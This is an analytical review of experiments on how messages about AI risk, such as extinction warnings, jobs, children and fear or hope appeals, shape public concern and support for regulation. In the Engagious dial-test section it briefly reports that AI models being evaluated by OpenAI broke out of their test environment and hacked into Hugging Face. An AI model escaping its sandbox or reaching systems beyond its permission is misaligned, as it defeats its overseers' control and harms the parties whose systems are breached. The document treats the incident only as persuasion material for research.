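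The exception is Study 2, where the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just short of significance. Someone who believes that extinction warnings distract from present harms might predict this drop, since a biased hiring tool may seem minor to a person who has just read about the end of humanity.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, and the two estimates are further apart than chance would easily explain. Study 2 included Britons, and its respondents rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Neither difference obviously explains why the effect disappeared. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points in impact and a rise of about 0.2 in likelihood. If concern is roughly likelihood multiplied by impact, it changes very little.

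Hoes and Gilardi also measured policy support and action. Study 2 included questions on AI governance and policies. Before narrowing the list of outcomes in Study 3, the researchers also asked respondents about a petition for responsible AI development and recorded whether they signed it. The article's main text reports no results for these measures, so it does not show whether either kind of headline makes people want more regulation.

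### Starting levels are not effects

In every arm of Study 3, respondents rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood. The article's abstract describes them as "much more concerned" with immediate risks, and Gilardi calls them "much more worried" in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

That is a little too strong. AI is already causing some present harms, so anyone paying attention should rate them as very likely within ten years. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction in 2050 should rate it as unlikely in that period. Respondents rated the impact of the two about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* also objects that the results show people think extinction is less likely, which is different from being less concerned about it. Someone who puts the chance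 of extinction at 5% may still worry about it more than about misinformation, which they consider certain.

But suppose people really are more worried about present harms. This is a difference in level, meaning how worried people are before they see any message. Persuasion is a treatment effect, the difference between people who saw a message and people who did not. These invented ratings of worry, out of ten, show how the two can come apart:

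| Arm | Worry about present harms | Worry about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Present-harm headlines | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Extinction headlines | 7.5 | 5.5 |

In every row, people worry much more about present harms than about extinction. But the extinction headlines raised worry about extinction by 0.5 points, while the present-harm headlines raised worry about present harms by only 0.1.

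It is reasonable to expect this pattern sometimes. Someone who has read about biased algorithms for years learns little from one more headline, and someone whose rating is already 9 out of 10 can barely raise it. A high rating can therefore mean that another message will have little effect. But people may also rate extinction low because they find it absurd, and then no headline will raise their rating.

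The article doesn't report whether present-harm headlines raised concern about present harms more than extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* interprets its graph as showing that extinction headlines raised concern about present harms at least as much as present-harm headlines did. That would fit with people having little left to learn about present harms, but it is an interpretation of a graph, and in the published estimates only Study 1's rise is still significant after the correction.

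To choose headlines, a campaigner who wants a law needs to know how each type of headline changes support for that law, compared with no headline. Even a full set of estimates would not show this. The MaxDiff ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which put existential risk last, does not show it either, because it has no such comparison.

### Why headlines are a weak test of distraction, and of nearness

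Respondents read five headlines, which takes perhaps a minute or two, and gave their ratings straight afterwards. But critics of extinction stories worry about years of coverage. The experiments can't show whether a small effect from each story would add up over those years or fade by the next morning.

The survey questions may also have undone any distraction. Being asked to rate biased algorithms makes a distracted person think about them again, and that person may then give the same answer as anyone else. An open question such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" would reveal more, because researchers could count how many people mention bias or jobs without a prompt.

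Ratings also let respondents score every risk highly. Someone can rate both extinction and job loss 9 out of 10, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. If headlines about extinction raise worry about extinction a lot and worry about bias a little, both ratings go up, but bias can fall in the ranking. Hoes and Gilardi also asked respondents to rank the risks and to say how important other societal issues were, but the main text of their paper does not report those answers.

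*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that distraction is more likely when a message is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. A headline that calls bias trivial compared with extinction might well lower concern about bias. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment did not compare dismissive extinction headlines with others.

The experiments provide even less evidence about nearness. Extinction and biased hiring differ in timing, but also in subject, severity, likelihood and how often people have heard about them. The headlines may also differ in emotional tone. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* examines tone by comparing appeals to fear and hope. If one set of headlines moved people more, any of these differences could be the reason. Menon and Zhang largely avoided this problem by keeping the harm the same.

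### Longer texts, and one result on regulation

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used mock news articles instead of headlines. In May 2024 the researchers gave some Americans an article on AI's benefits and others an article on its risks, each about 400 words long. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care and education. On education, the first promised personalised teaching and the second warned that students might never learn to write properly. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else.

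All the answers were on seven-point scales. The figures are differences from the control group:

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
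| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

(The second and third rows are identical in the article, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The risks article raised support for regulation, so a short text about mostly familiar harms can change people's answers about policy. But this change was about a quarter as large as the change in how people expected AI to affect their lives. This may be partly because many Americans already wanted regulation, as earlier polls had found, which left less room for an increase.

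The experiment had no article about extinction, so it can't show whether the risks article worked because its harms were near. The estimated effects may also be somewhat too large, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, and the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the benefits group and 877 in the risks group. If the groups started out equal in size, about a third of the people assigned an article were removed. Those who remained were probably more patient and perhaps more interested in AI, in which case the comparison with the control group is no longer fully random.

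An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used messages of only one sentence. One said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and the other said that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". According to the *Science Communication* article, support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the threatening one and 58% with neither. The four-hundred-word messages seem to have had more effect than these single sentences, although the two experiments also differ in content and year.

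The same article cites a more direct test of nearness, a 2023 study by Choi. People saw more risk in AI, but not more benefit, when its effects were due in the near future rather than the distant future. This is some evidence that nearness raises perceived risk, but it fits poorly with Menon and Zhang's finding that nearer dates did not generally raise worry about jobs.

Longer warnings about catastrophe can also change people's opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 US residents before and after they read excerpts from three articles. For 97 of them, the excerpts warned of catastrophe and major harm to society, and one said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. These excerpts had a substantial effect on opinions. The other 718 read neutral explanations of how AI systems work, and whether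 these described the systems in human terms made little or no difference. The claims a text makes about AI seem to matter much more than whether it makes AI sound human. But the catastrophe excerpts also said that time was running out, so their effect could come from severity, urgency or both.

These studies have not shown how long such changes last. *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten surveys in which 500 people in total saw news articles or videos about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of its probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The researchers did not ask them again later.

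### Why some people reject the extinction warning

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey of Americans, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* put the statement to another 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some comments counted under more than one.

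| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example | What the objection is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | "It's not nuclear war bad" | Severity, urgency or both |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" | Plausibility |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" | Distance in time |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" | Plausibility |
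| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "AI technology should be embraced" | Neither |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" | Mostly plausibility |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" | Plausibility |

Two people also said that AI could not hurt anyone without a body. The themes about plausibility add up to 41%, though the true share is lower because some people gave several of these reasons. Distance in time accounts for at least 22%. It is also part of the largest theme. Some people put climate change or nuclear war first because those dangers seemed closer, and 7.9% of comments said both that other problems mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat.

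(Psychologists count unlikelihood as a form of psychological distance, so in their terms nearly all of these objections are about distance. For someone writing a message, though, "not soon" and "not possible" need different answers.)

Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous in 50 years might change their mind on hearing that experts expect it in five. Someone who thinks a computer can only do what people program it to do will probably find five years even less believable than 50. A similar mix of reactions may explain Menon and Zhang's result.

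Rethink Priorities suggests another answer to "not yet", which is that preparations have to start well in advance. This argument does not depend on the danger being near. It also addresses a gap in the reasoning of many commenters, who saw no need to worry in 2023 because AI could not cause extinction that year, but did not explain why it would be safe to wait.

The statement's wording probably produced some of the disagreement. Many people objected specifically to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some of them may still support regulating AI. The comparison also led people to weigh AI against other problems, so concern about those problems could count against agreeing. People under the median age of about 30 were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many comments on this theme mentioned climate change. The researchers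 did not plan the age comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

The comments are not experimental evidence, and the people who wrote them may not know why they disagree. Someone who dislikes the statement for a vaguer reason might write "not yet" because it is easy to defend, and would still disagree after hearing that the danger is close. Rethink Priorities proposes testing replies to particular objections. One version could ask people which objection they hold, then randomly give them an argument that the danger is near, an argument that it is possible, or neither. If the first argument mainly persuades people who say "not yet" and the second mainly persuades people who say "impossible", the stated reasons are probably real.

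## Ranking campaign messages: jobs and children against extinction

The comments on the CAIS statement help explain why some people reject a warning about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie, recommends that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead. In its October 2025 survey experiment, 1,063 Americans chose repeatedly between short messages about AI. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children came second and messages about extinction came last.

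This is good evidence of which tested messages Americans found most compelling that week, but much weaker evidence of which would get anyone to act.

### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

The survey, run on 20 and 21 October, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length but differed in tactic. For example, some stated a risk, while others appealed to what most people think or told a very short story.

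Each respondent answered 15 questions. A question showed four messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. That makes 60 message slots per person, so each message appeared about 3.3 times per person (60 / 18) and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = 100 × (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

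A message scores +20 if people pick it as best in 35% of its showings and as worst in 15%. If everyone chose at random, each message would be picked as best and as worst equally often, a quarter of the time each, and would score about 0.

Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairings and leaves the order of the middle two unknown. Fifteen questions therefore give 75 comparisons per person and about 80,000 overall, or roughly 520 for each of the 153 possible pairs of messages. If all the showings were independent, the standard error of a score near zero would be about 1.2 points. The actual error is somewhat higher because the same person's choices are correlated, but a 10-point gap between two messages would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

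Trippenbach and colleagues chose forced choice because ratings often fail to separate messages. Many people give everything a high score, and some rate more generously than others. Ranking all 18 messages would avoid this but would be tiring. Forced choice makes people show which messages they prefer, and the researchers argue that it resembles real life, where people have to set priorities. It also avoids ceiling effects, which matters here because so many Americans already want AI regulation.

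### Which messages won, and with whom

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over responded strongly |
| Children | Second, with the smallest spread between its messages | Women and people aged 65 and over responded strongly; people without children ranked it second |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
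| Inequality | More often worst than best | Ages 25–34 were more receptive |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | Ages 35–44 were more receptive |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six at ages 18–24 |

Existential risk generally did worst in the paper's results, but not among 18–24-year-olds. This contradicts the abstract, which says it did worst "across all demographics".

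The mental-health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, a first-person line about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. The other two messages averaged zero, so the theme's average is a third of that message's score. The low average therefore mostly reflects dislike of one message and is weak evidence that Americans don't care about AI and mental health.

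The same problem could affect any of the themes, including extinction. The survey measures each message precisely, but it includes only three messages per theme. Suppose that messages on the same theme have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of three then estimates how well messages on that theme do in general with a standard error of 10 / √3, or 5.8 points. The gap between two themes has a standard error of 8.2 points. Surveying a million people would not reduce these numbers, but testing 12 messages per theme would halve them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages and call for more testing.

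They also conclude that a message's theme matters more than its tactic. This may be right for jobs and children, since both did well whichever tactic the message used. The mental-health result fits this conclusion less well, because one message on that theme was average and another, with a different tactic, was very unpopular.

### A last-placed message may still work

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores across all 18 messages have to average about zero, whether the messages are brilliant or useless. These invented figures show two situations that would give the same ranking:

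| Message | Would sign a petition, case A | Would sign a petition, case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Jobs | 28% | 20% |
| Children | 27% | 19% |
| Extinction | 23% | 15% |

In both cases jobs beats children by one point and extinction by five. But in case A even the extinction message wins signatures, so a group that specialises in extinction should keep using it. In case B the jobs message has no effect and the other two put people off signing, so the best choice is to send no message. The October survey had no control group, so its results can't be used to distinguish between the two cases.

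Other studies offer some evidence that extinction messages have an effect. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made AI seem more capable of existential harm. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People may be poor judges of how much a text has changed them, so the true effects could be much smaller.

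Comparisons between groups are relative too. Women scored the children messages higher than men did, which means only that women preferred them more strongly to the other messages on offer. If women found every message more alarming than men did, the scores would not show it. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns about AI and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in their answers. Much of the difference between people is therefore in how worried they are about AI generally, which MaxDiff scores leave out.

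The scores also hide disagreement. A message that 30% pick as best and 50% pick as worst scores −20, and so does a dull one that 5% pick as best and 25% pick as worst. A candidate who needs a majority might avoid both, but a group looking for a few thousand committed volunteers should much prefer the first, because most of the people who dislike it will just not join.

This matters because Trippenbach and colleagues want to reach some groups more than others. They used a separate survey in five countries to identify groups who are worried about AI and unusually likely to take political action. One group, the "World Guardians", is relatively affluent and progressive, votes and signs petitions, and thinks of AI alongside other threats to society. They might well like extinction messages more than the average American does, but the paper does not report how they ranked the 18 messages.

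Researchers could partly fix the problem by asking, after each set of four, whether all, some or none of the messages would make the respondent act. This would give the scores a meaningful zero, but they would still rely on people predicting their own behaviour. It would be better to add a control group that reads no message, then give everyone a chance to sign a petition.

### The psychological case against extinction messages

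Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons to expect extinction messages to fail.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and people defend themselves by avoiding or rejecting the reminder and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. On this view, the title of a book Soares co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gets attention because it is bold, but most people then dismiss it for the same reason.

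People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 11. If AI speeds up its own development, progress could be exponential, and people who expect steady gains will find a scenario of very rapid progress, such as *AI 2027*, unrealistic.

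The remaining reason is the self-reference effect, which means that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people can imagine losing a job, but an AI takeover is harder to relate to because nobody has lived through one and most people have only seen something like it in films about killer robots.

The survey doesn't test any of these three explanations. Extinction messages came last, as all three predict, but many other explanations predict the same result. The paper states in its limitations section that it applies these theories to AI by inference and that controlled studies still have to test them. Such a study could show people the same warning with and without an explicit mention of death, or teach half of the participants about doubling before they read the warning.

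Some of the results count against the explanation that reminders of death put people off. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The authors suggest that current fears about global security helped. If so, people who are worried enough will engage with messages about mass death.

The paper discusses a similar counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. The paper's answer is that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. This is a reasonable defence of the self-reference argument, but it doesn't support the argument about death, because the film showed so much death.

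Exponential growth does not obviously favour one theme over another. AI has to improve quickly to either replace most workers or cause extinction soon, although people can easily worry about their jobs without thinking about growth rates.

Of these results, the self-reference effect best fits the success of the jobs messages. But people without children ranked the children theme second, and a line about a therapist should feel personal to anyone who has needed one. The effect also concerns memory, whereas respondents could see the messages when they chose.

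Perhaps people think extinction is unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources, but the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Someone with these views may find a message about something probable more compelling without avoiding the subject of extinction. They might respond well to evidence that the risk is higher than they thought.

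Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that, by November 2025, three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass movement and no strong evidence of growing concern. We don't know what would have happened without the warnings, though, and polls suggest that concern that AI could threaten human survival has grown a lot since 2023. The warnings may or may not have caused this growth, but the claim that people have heard them and don't care is harder to defend than it was a year ago.

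### Why children might be a strong theme

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Slightly more people were concerned about AI disrupting relationships (60%) than jobs (57%). Among parents, 52% worried that their child would become friends with an AI and 69% that their child would form a romantic relationship with one.

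That August, news broke about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and his conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI suicide" then rose sharply and searches for "AI regulation" also rose. Searches about regulation had stayed near zero after the CAIS statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Participants in the study's focus groups repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide.

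The authors explain this partly by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event as more common when they can easily think of an example. The search data are better evidence than the survey in one respect, because these people looked up regulation without a researcher asking them to. But the data concern a real death and a lawsuit, with weeks of news coverage. A campaign message about children is not such an event, and might affect searches no more than the CAIS statement did. The authors call the data illustrative and note that searches may not predict lasting interest.

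It is also hard to tell which feature of the children theme makes it popular. A message about a child and a chatbot is more concrete than one about extinction, but it also has an innocent victim, a company to blame and a fairly obvious remedy. Similar cases have already happened, too. Messages about jobs also differ from those about extinction in several of these ways. The paper treats the ranking as evidence that "tangible" messages work, but it could equally be evidence that familiar or believable messages do.

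*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that comes closer to separating the effect of concreteness from that of subject. The most compelling story it tested was set in a hypothetical future and described an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The other stories came from real news reports. So a danger that has not happened, of a kind that could kill very many people, can be as compelling as real events when the writer gives it a victim. A good follow-up to the October survey would compare concrete and abstract versions of messages on every theme.

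### Would people do what they say?

The respondents judged which messages were most compelling, or would be most likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. People are not always good at making such judgements. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran a randomised trial with the British branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but the trial found the opposite. The ads that did best combined a direct instruction with a picture of the effects of climate change.

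That trial compared tones of voice, not themes, and clicking on an ad is a small action. Still, its result is a reason to be cautious about rankings based on what people say will move them. Outside a survey, people usually see one message at a time while doing something else, and they respond or scroll past without comparing it to three others.

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. As it reports in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), extinction came last again, but jobs ranked much lower than in the American survey, and AI's effect on the environment came first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the scores on the trial's index of willingness to act:

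| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The October survey did not include the environment among its six themes, so jobs were not ranked against it, and a theme's rank depends on which others are tested. The studies also differed in country, date and method, and it is not clear which of these differences explains the weaker result for jobs. The British trial had no separate theme about children. The LessWrong post suggests that such a theme would have ranked above harm to relationships in general.

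By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is a better outcome measure than a preference between messages, but the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which argument led people to sign. Extinction's score of 14 means a small positive effect only if zero on the index stands for people who read nothing. Extinction has now ranked last in two studies with different methods, which makes it less likely that three badly written messages explain the American result.

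Both studies come from people with an interest in campaigning. Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote the American paper. The press release for Seismic's earlier survey, *On the razor's edge*, advertised five groups "primed for civic action". In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab promised to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations on messaging and strategy.

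This isn't a reason to dismiss the results, because campaigners lose money and time if they pick the wrong message and so have good reason to want accurate answers. The greater risk is in how the messages were worded. Trippenbach and colleagues present their survey as validating an argument that extinction messages don't work, and people who expect a theme to fail may write weaker messages for it without noticing. A future survey could avoid this by asking people who believe in each theme to write its messages.

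### Worried about work, but not about policy

The paper's focus groups complicate its advice about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the risk to political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could pick a jobs message as the most compelling of four and then sign up for a course. The message would have raised their concern and changed their behaviour without helping a campaign for a law.

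Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in their personalised stories about policy failures. The stories made the consequences concrete but sometimes left the institutions and policies behind them vague. A story about one person's trouble can lead readers to ask what that person should do. If campaigners want people to think about government, their messages about jobs probably need to include what the government could do.

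The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" in the focus groups were mostly white-collar workers who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. Some of them saw job loss as a political problem rather than a private one, and said it resulted from rich people and technology companies pursuing money. A jobs message might only need to remind them of this explanation.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will eventually help with catastrophic risks too. Outrage about chatbots and suicide might lead to independent audits, testing before release and rules on liability, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of one environmental agenda. They warn that a campaign could stall after winning something narrow, such as an age limit for chatbots, and do not claim that progress on the larger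 risks will follow by itself.

The survey doesn't test this hope, since respondents never said which policies they wanted. Campaigners also don't have to choose a single theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that opens with current problems, including jobs and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. MaxDiff can't evaluate a sequence like that, because it scores each message on its own.

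## Expert warnings, emotional appeals and a real incident

Engagious, a research firm, developed its recommended sequence in dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to rate a message as they hear it and usually discuss it afterwards. It ran one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, each with conservative and liberal men and women. Between the rounds, the researchers replaced warnings from the heads of AI companies with an account of something an AI had done. The August script made catastrophe much more believable. The real incident may well be the reason, but the tests can't establish this.

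### Replacing a warning with an incident

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

A week before that round, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, an online library of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). More details came out over the following weeks, and Engagious replaced the three executives in the August script with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real, and Engagious describes the persuasive effect as "sizable".

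This makes sense because a warning from an executive works only on people who trust the executive, and some may suspect that a company head who calls AI dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. An incident requires less trust. It also gives contrary evidence to people who reject extinction warnings because they think a computer only does what people tell it to do. But the audience still has to make a large leap from a break-in to AI killing everyone.

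Engagious recommends presenting the case in this order:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future catastrophe: people using AI to cause mass harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific safeguards: tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

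The researchers expected from the start that they would need to discuss present problems first to be credible when they talked about catastrophe, but they did not expect to need a real example in between. Engagious reports no comparison with any other order, so its results support the August script as a whole more than they support its order. Participants might have found the incident just as convincing if they had heard it first.

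### Why the two rounds cannot isolate the incident's effect

The researchers changed at least three parts of the script between July and August:

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| What AI does to people | It makes them "dumber" | It is "dehumanizing" |

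Any of these changes could have helped. The line about dehumanisation scored much better than the one it replaced, because people who used AI did not think it was making them less intelligent. Participants who agree with the opening of a script may be more willing to accept the rest. Admitting that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film may also disarm people about to raise that objection. In August, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

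Even the change in the first row is really two changes, since the researchers removed the executives and added the incident. If conservatives disliked hearing from technology executives, removing the warnings might have helped with nothing in their place. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to one of four scripts:

| | Without the incident | With the incident |
|---|---|---|
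| Without the executives | A | B |
| With the executives | C | D |

The difference between B and A is the effect of the incident, and the difference between C and A is the effect of the warnings. Script D would show whether an incident makes the executives more believable. Engagious tested something like C in July and something like B in August, so its comparison combines the effect of adding an incident with the effect of removing the warnings.

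It also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August participants may have differed from the July ones, and they took part after two or three more weeks of news about AI.

The groups were small too. Engagious doesn't give their sizes, but if each had ten people, there were 40 per round. On a yes/no question, comparing two rounds of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more. For conservatives alone, with 20 people per round, the difference would have to be about 44 points. Dial ratings are finer than yes/no answers, which makes smaller differences easier to detect. But people in a discussion influence each other, so ten opinions from one group provide less information than ten from people asked separately.

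Dial tests are better for finding out which lines fail and why. A survey might have shown that the line about AI making people dumber was weak, but probably not that the same people worried about AI's effect on children's education. Engagious also tested a script for the other side, with promises of rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of its claims. That is encouraging for campaigners who want safeguards, but opponents can rewrite their script as well.

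### Does an incident have to be real?

No published randomised experiment from 2026 appears to compare a real AI incident with a hypothetical one. The closest evidence comes from the earlier study *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Its researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia how concerned they were about AI, before and after giving each of them one short story. The stories covered subjects such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics.

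All the stories raised concern, but everyone read one, so there was no control group. The versions about a victim raised concern by only 0.06 more on the study's measure. Readers' vividness ratings accounted for about two thirds of that difference.

The hypothetical story about a nerve agent still did better than the stories from real news reports, so a message about AI doesn't always have to describe a real event. But a nerve agent is much deadlier than a facial recognition error, and the same story might have done even better if it had been true.

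Whether an event is real may matter more when people doubt that it could happen. Most people already know that chemical weapons exist and that some people would use them, but far fewer have a reason to believe that an AI would break into another company's computers without being asked. A real case of this therefore gives many people new information.

To test this, researchers could give two groups the same account of an AI leaving its test environment. One group would read that it happened in July 2026, and the other that researchers think it could happen. A control group would read nothing. As a manipulation check, researchers could ask participants whether today's AI systems can do this. At the end, they would also need to ask who had recognised the incident, because some people in the hypothetical group would know it was real.

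A message about a real incident might not be more effective than one about a hypothetical incident. People could find it reassuring that the real incident happened and nobody died, whereas someone writing a hypothetical story can make the consequences as bad as they like.

### Backing safeguards without fearing catastrophe

In July, participants supported all six safeguards whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People can have many other reasons to support them. Conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China obtaining chips and using them against the United States, which is a reason to want export controls even for someone who dismisses the risk of rogue AI. Someone who dislikes a nearby data centre may want more say over the next one.

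National polling also suggests that support for regulation did not depend on the incident. In a survey that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026).

The dial tests could have missed an effect of fear on policy support if support was already near its maximum (a ceiling effect). People who fear catastrophe might feel more strongly about the safeguards, or accept a more costly policy.

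Fear of catastrophe also doesn't guarantee that people will treat AI as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. While 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

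The wording of a policy also matters. Conservatives in the dial tests distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals supported the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Doubts like hers may help explain why frightening people is not always the best way to win support for regulation.

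### Fear, hope and the choice of policy

Johanna Roniger tested emotional appeals in a randomised experiment with about 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article, and a fourth group was the control. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

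| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it; hope was highest, but not significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Fear article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk more about AI risk | Fear and hope articles both raised it slightly |

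The fear article clearly raised perceived risk, which respondents rated from 1 to 7. Among people who read it, 9% gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. People who read the article were also about a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

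A frightening article about catastrophe moved people towards the warning, which is some evidence against the psychological case that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes against extinction messages. But readers also found it less credible than the other articles, and this seems to have limited its effect.

How could the fear article raise concern most while the hope article did at least as well on regulation? People may need to believe two things before they support a regulator: that there is a danger, and that a regulator can do something about it. In Roniger's data, fear went with more support for regulation, but so did believing that regulation would be effective, and the hope article did better on this belief. A simple model is:

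effect on support = (change in fear × weight of fear) + (change in belief that regulation works × weight of that belief)

Suppose fear has a weight of 0.2 and the belief that regulation works has a weight of 0.3. These invented figures show how the less frightening article can win:

| Article | Change in fear | Change in belief that regulation works | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
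| Hope | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 |

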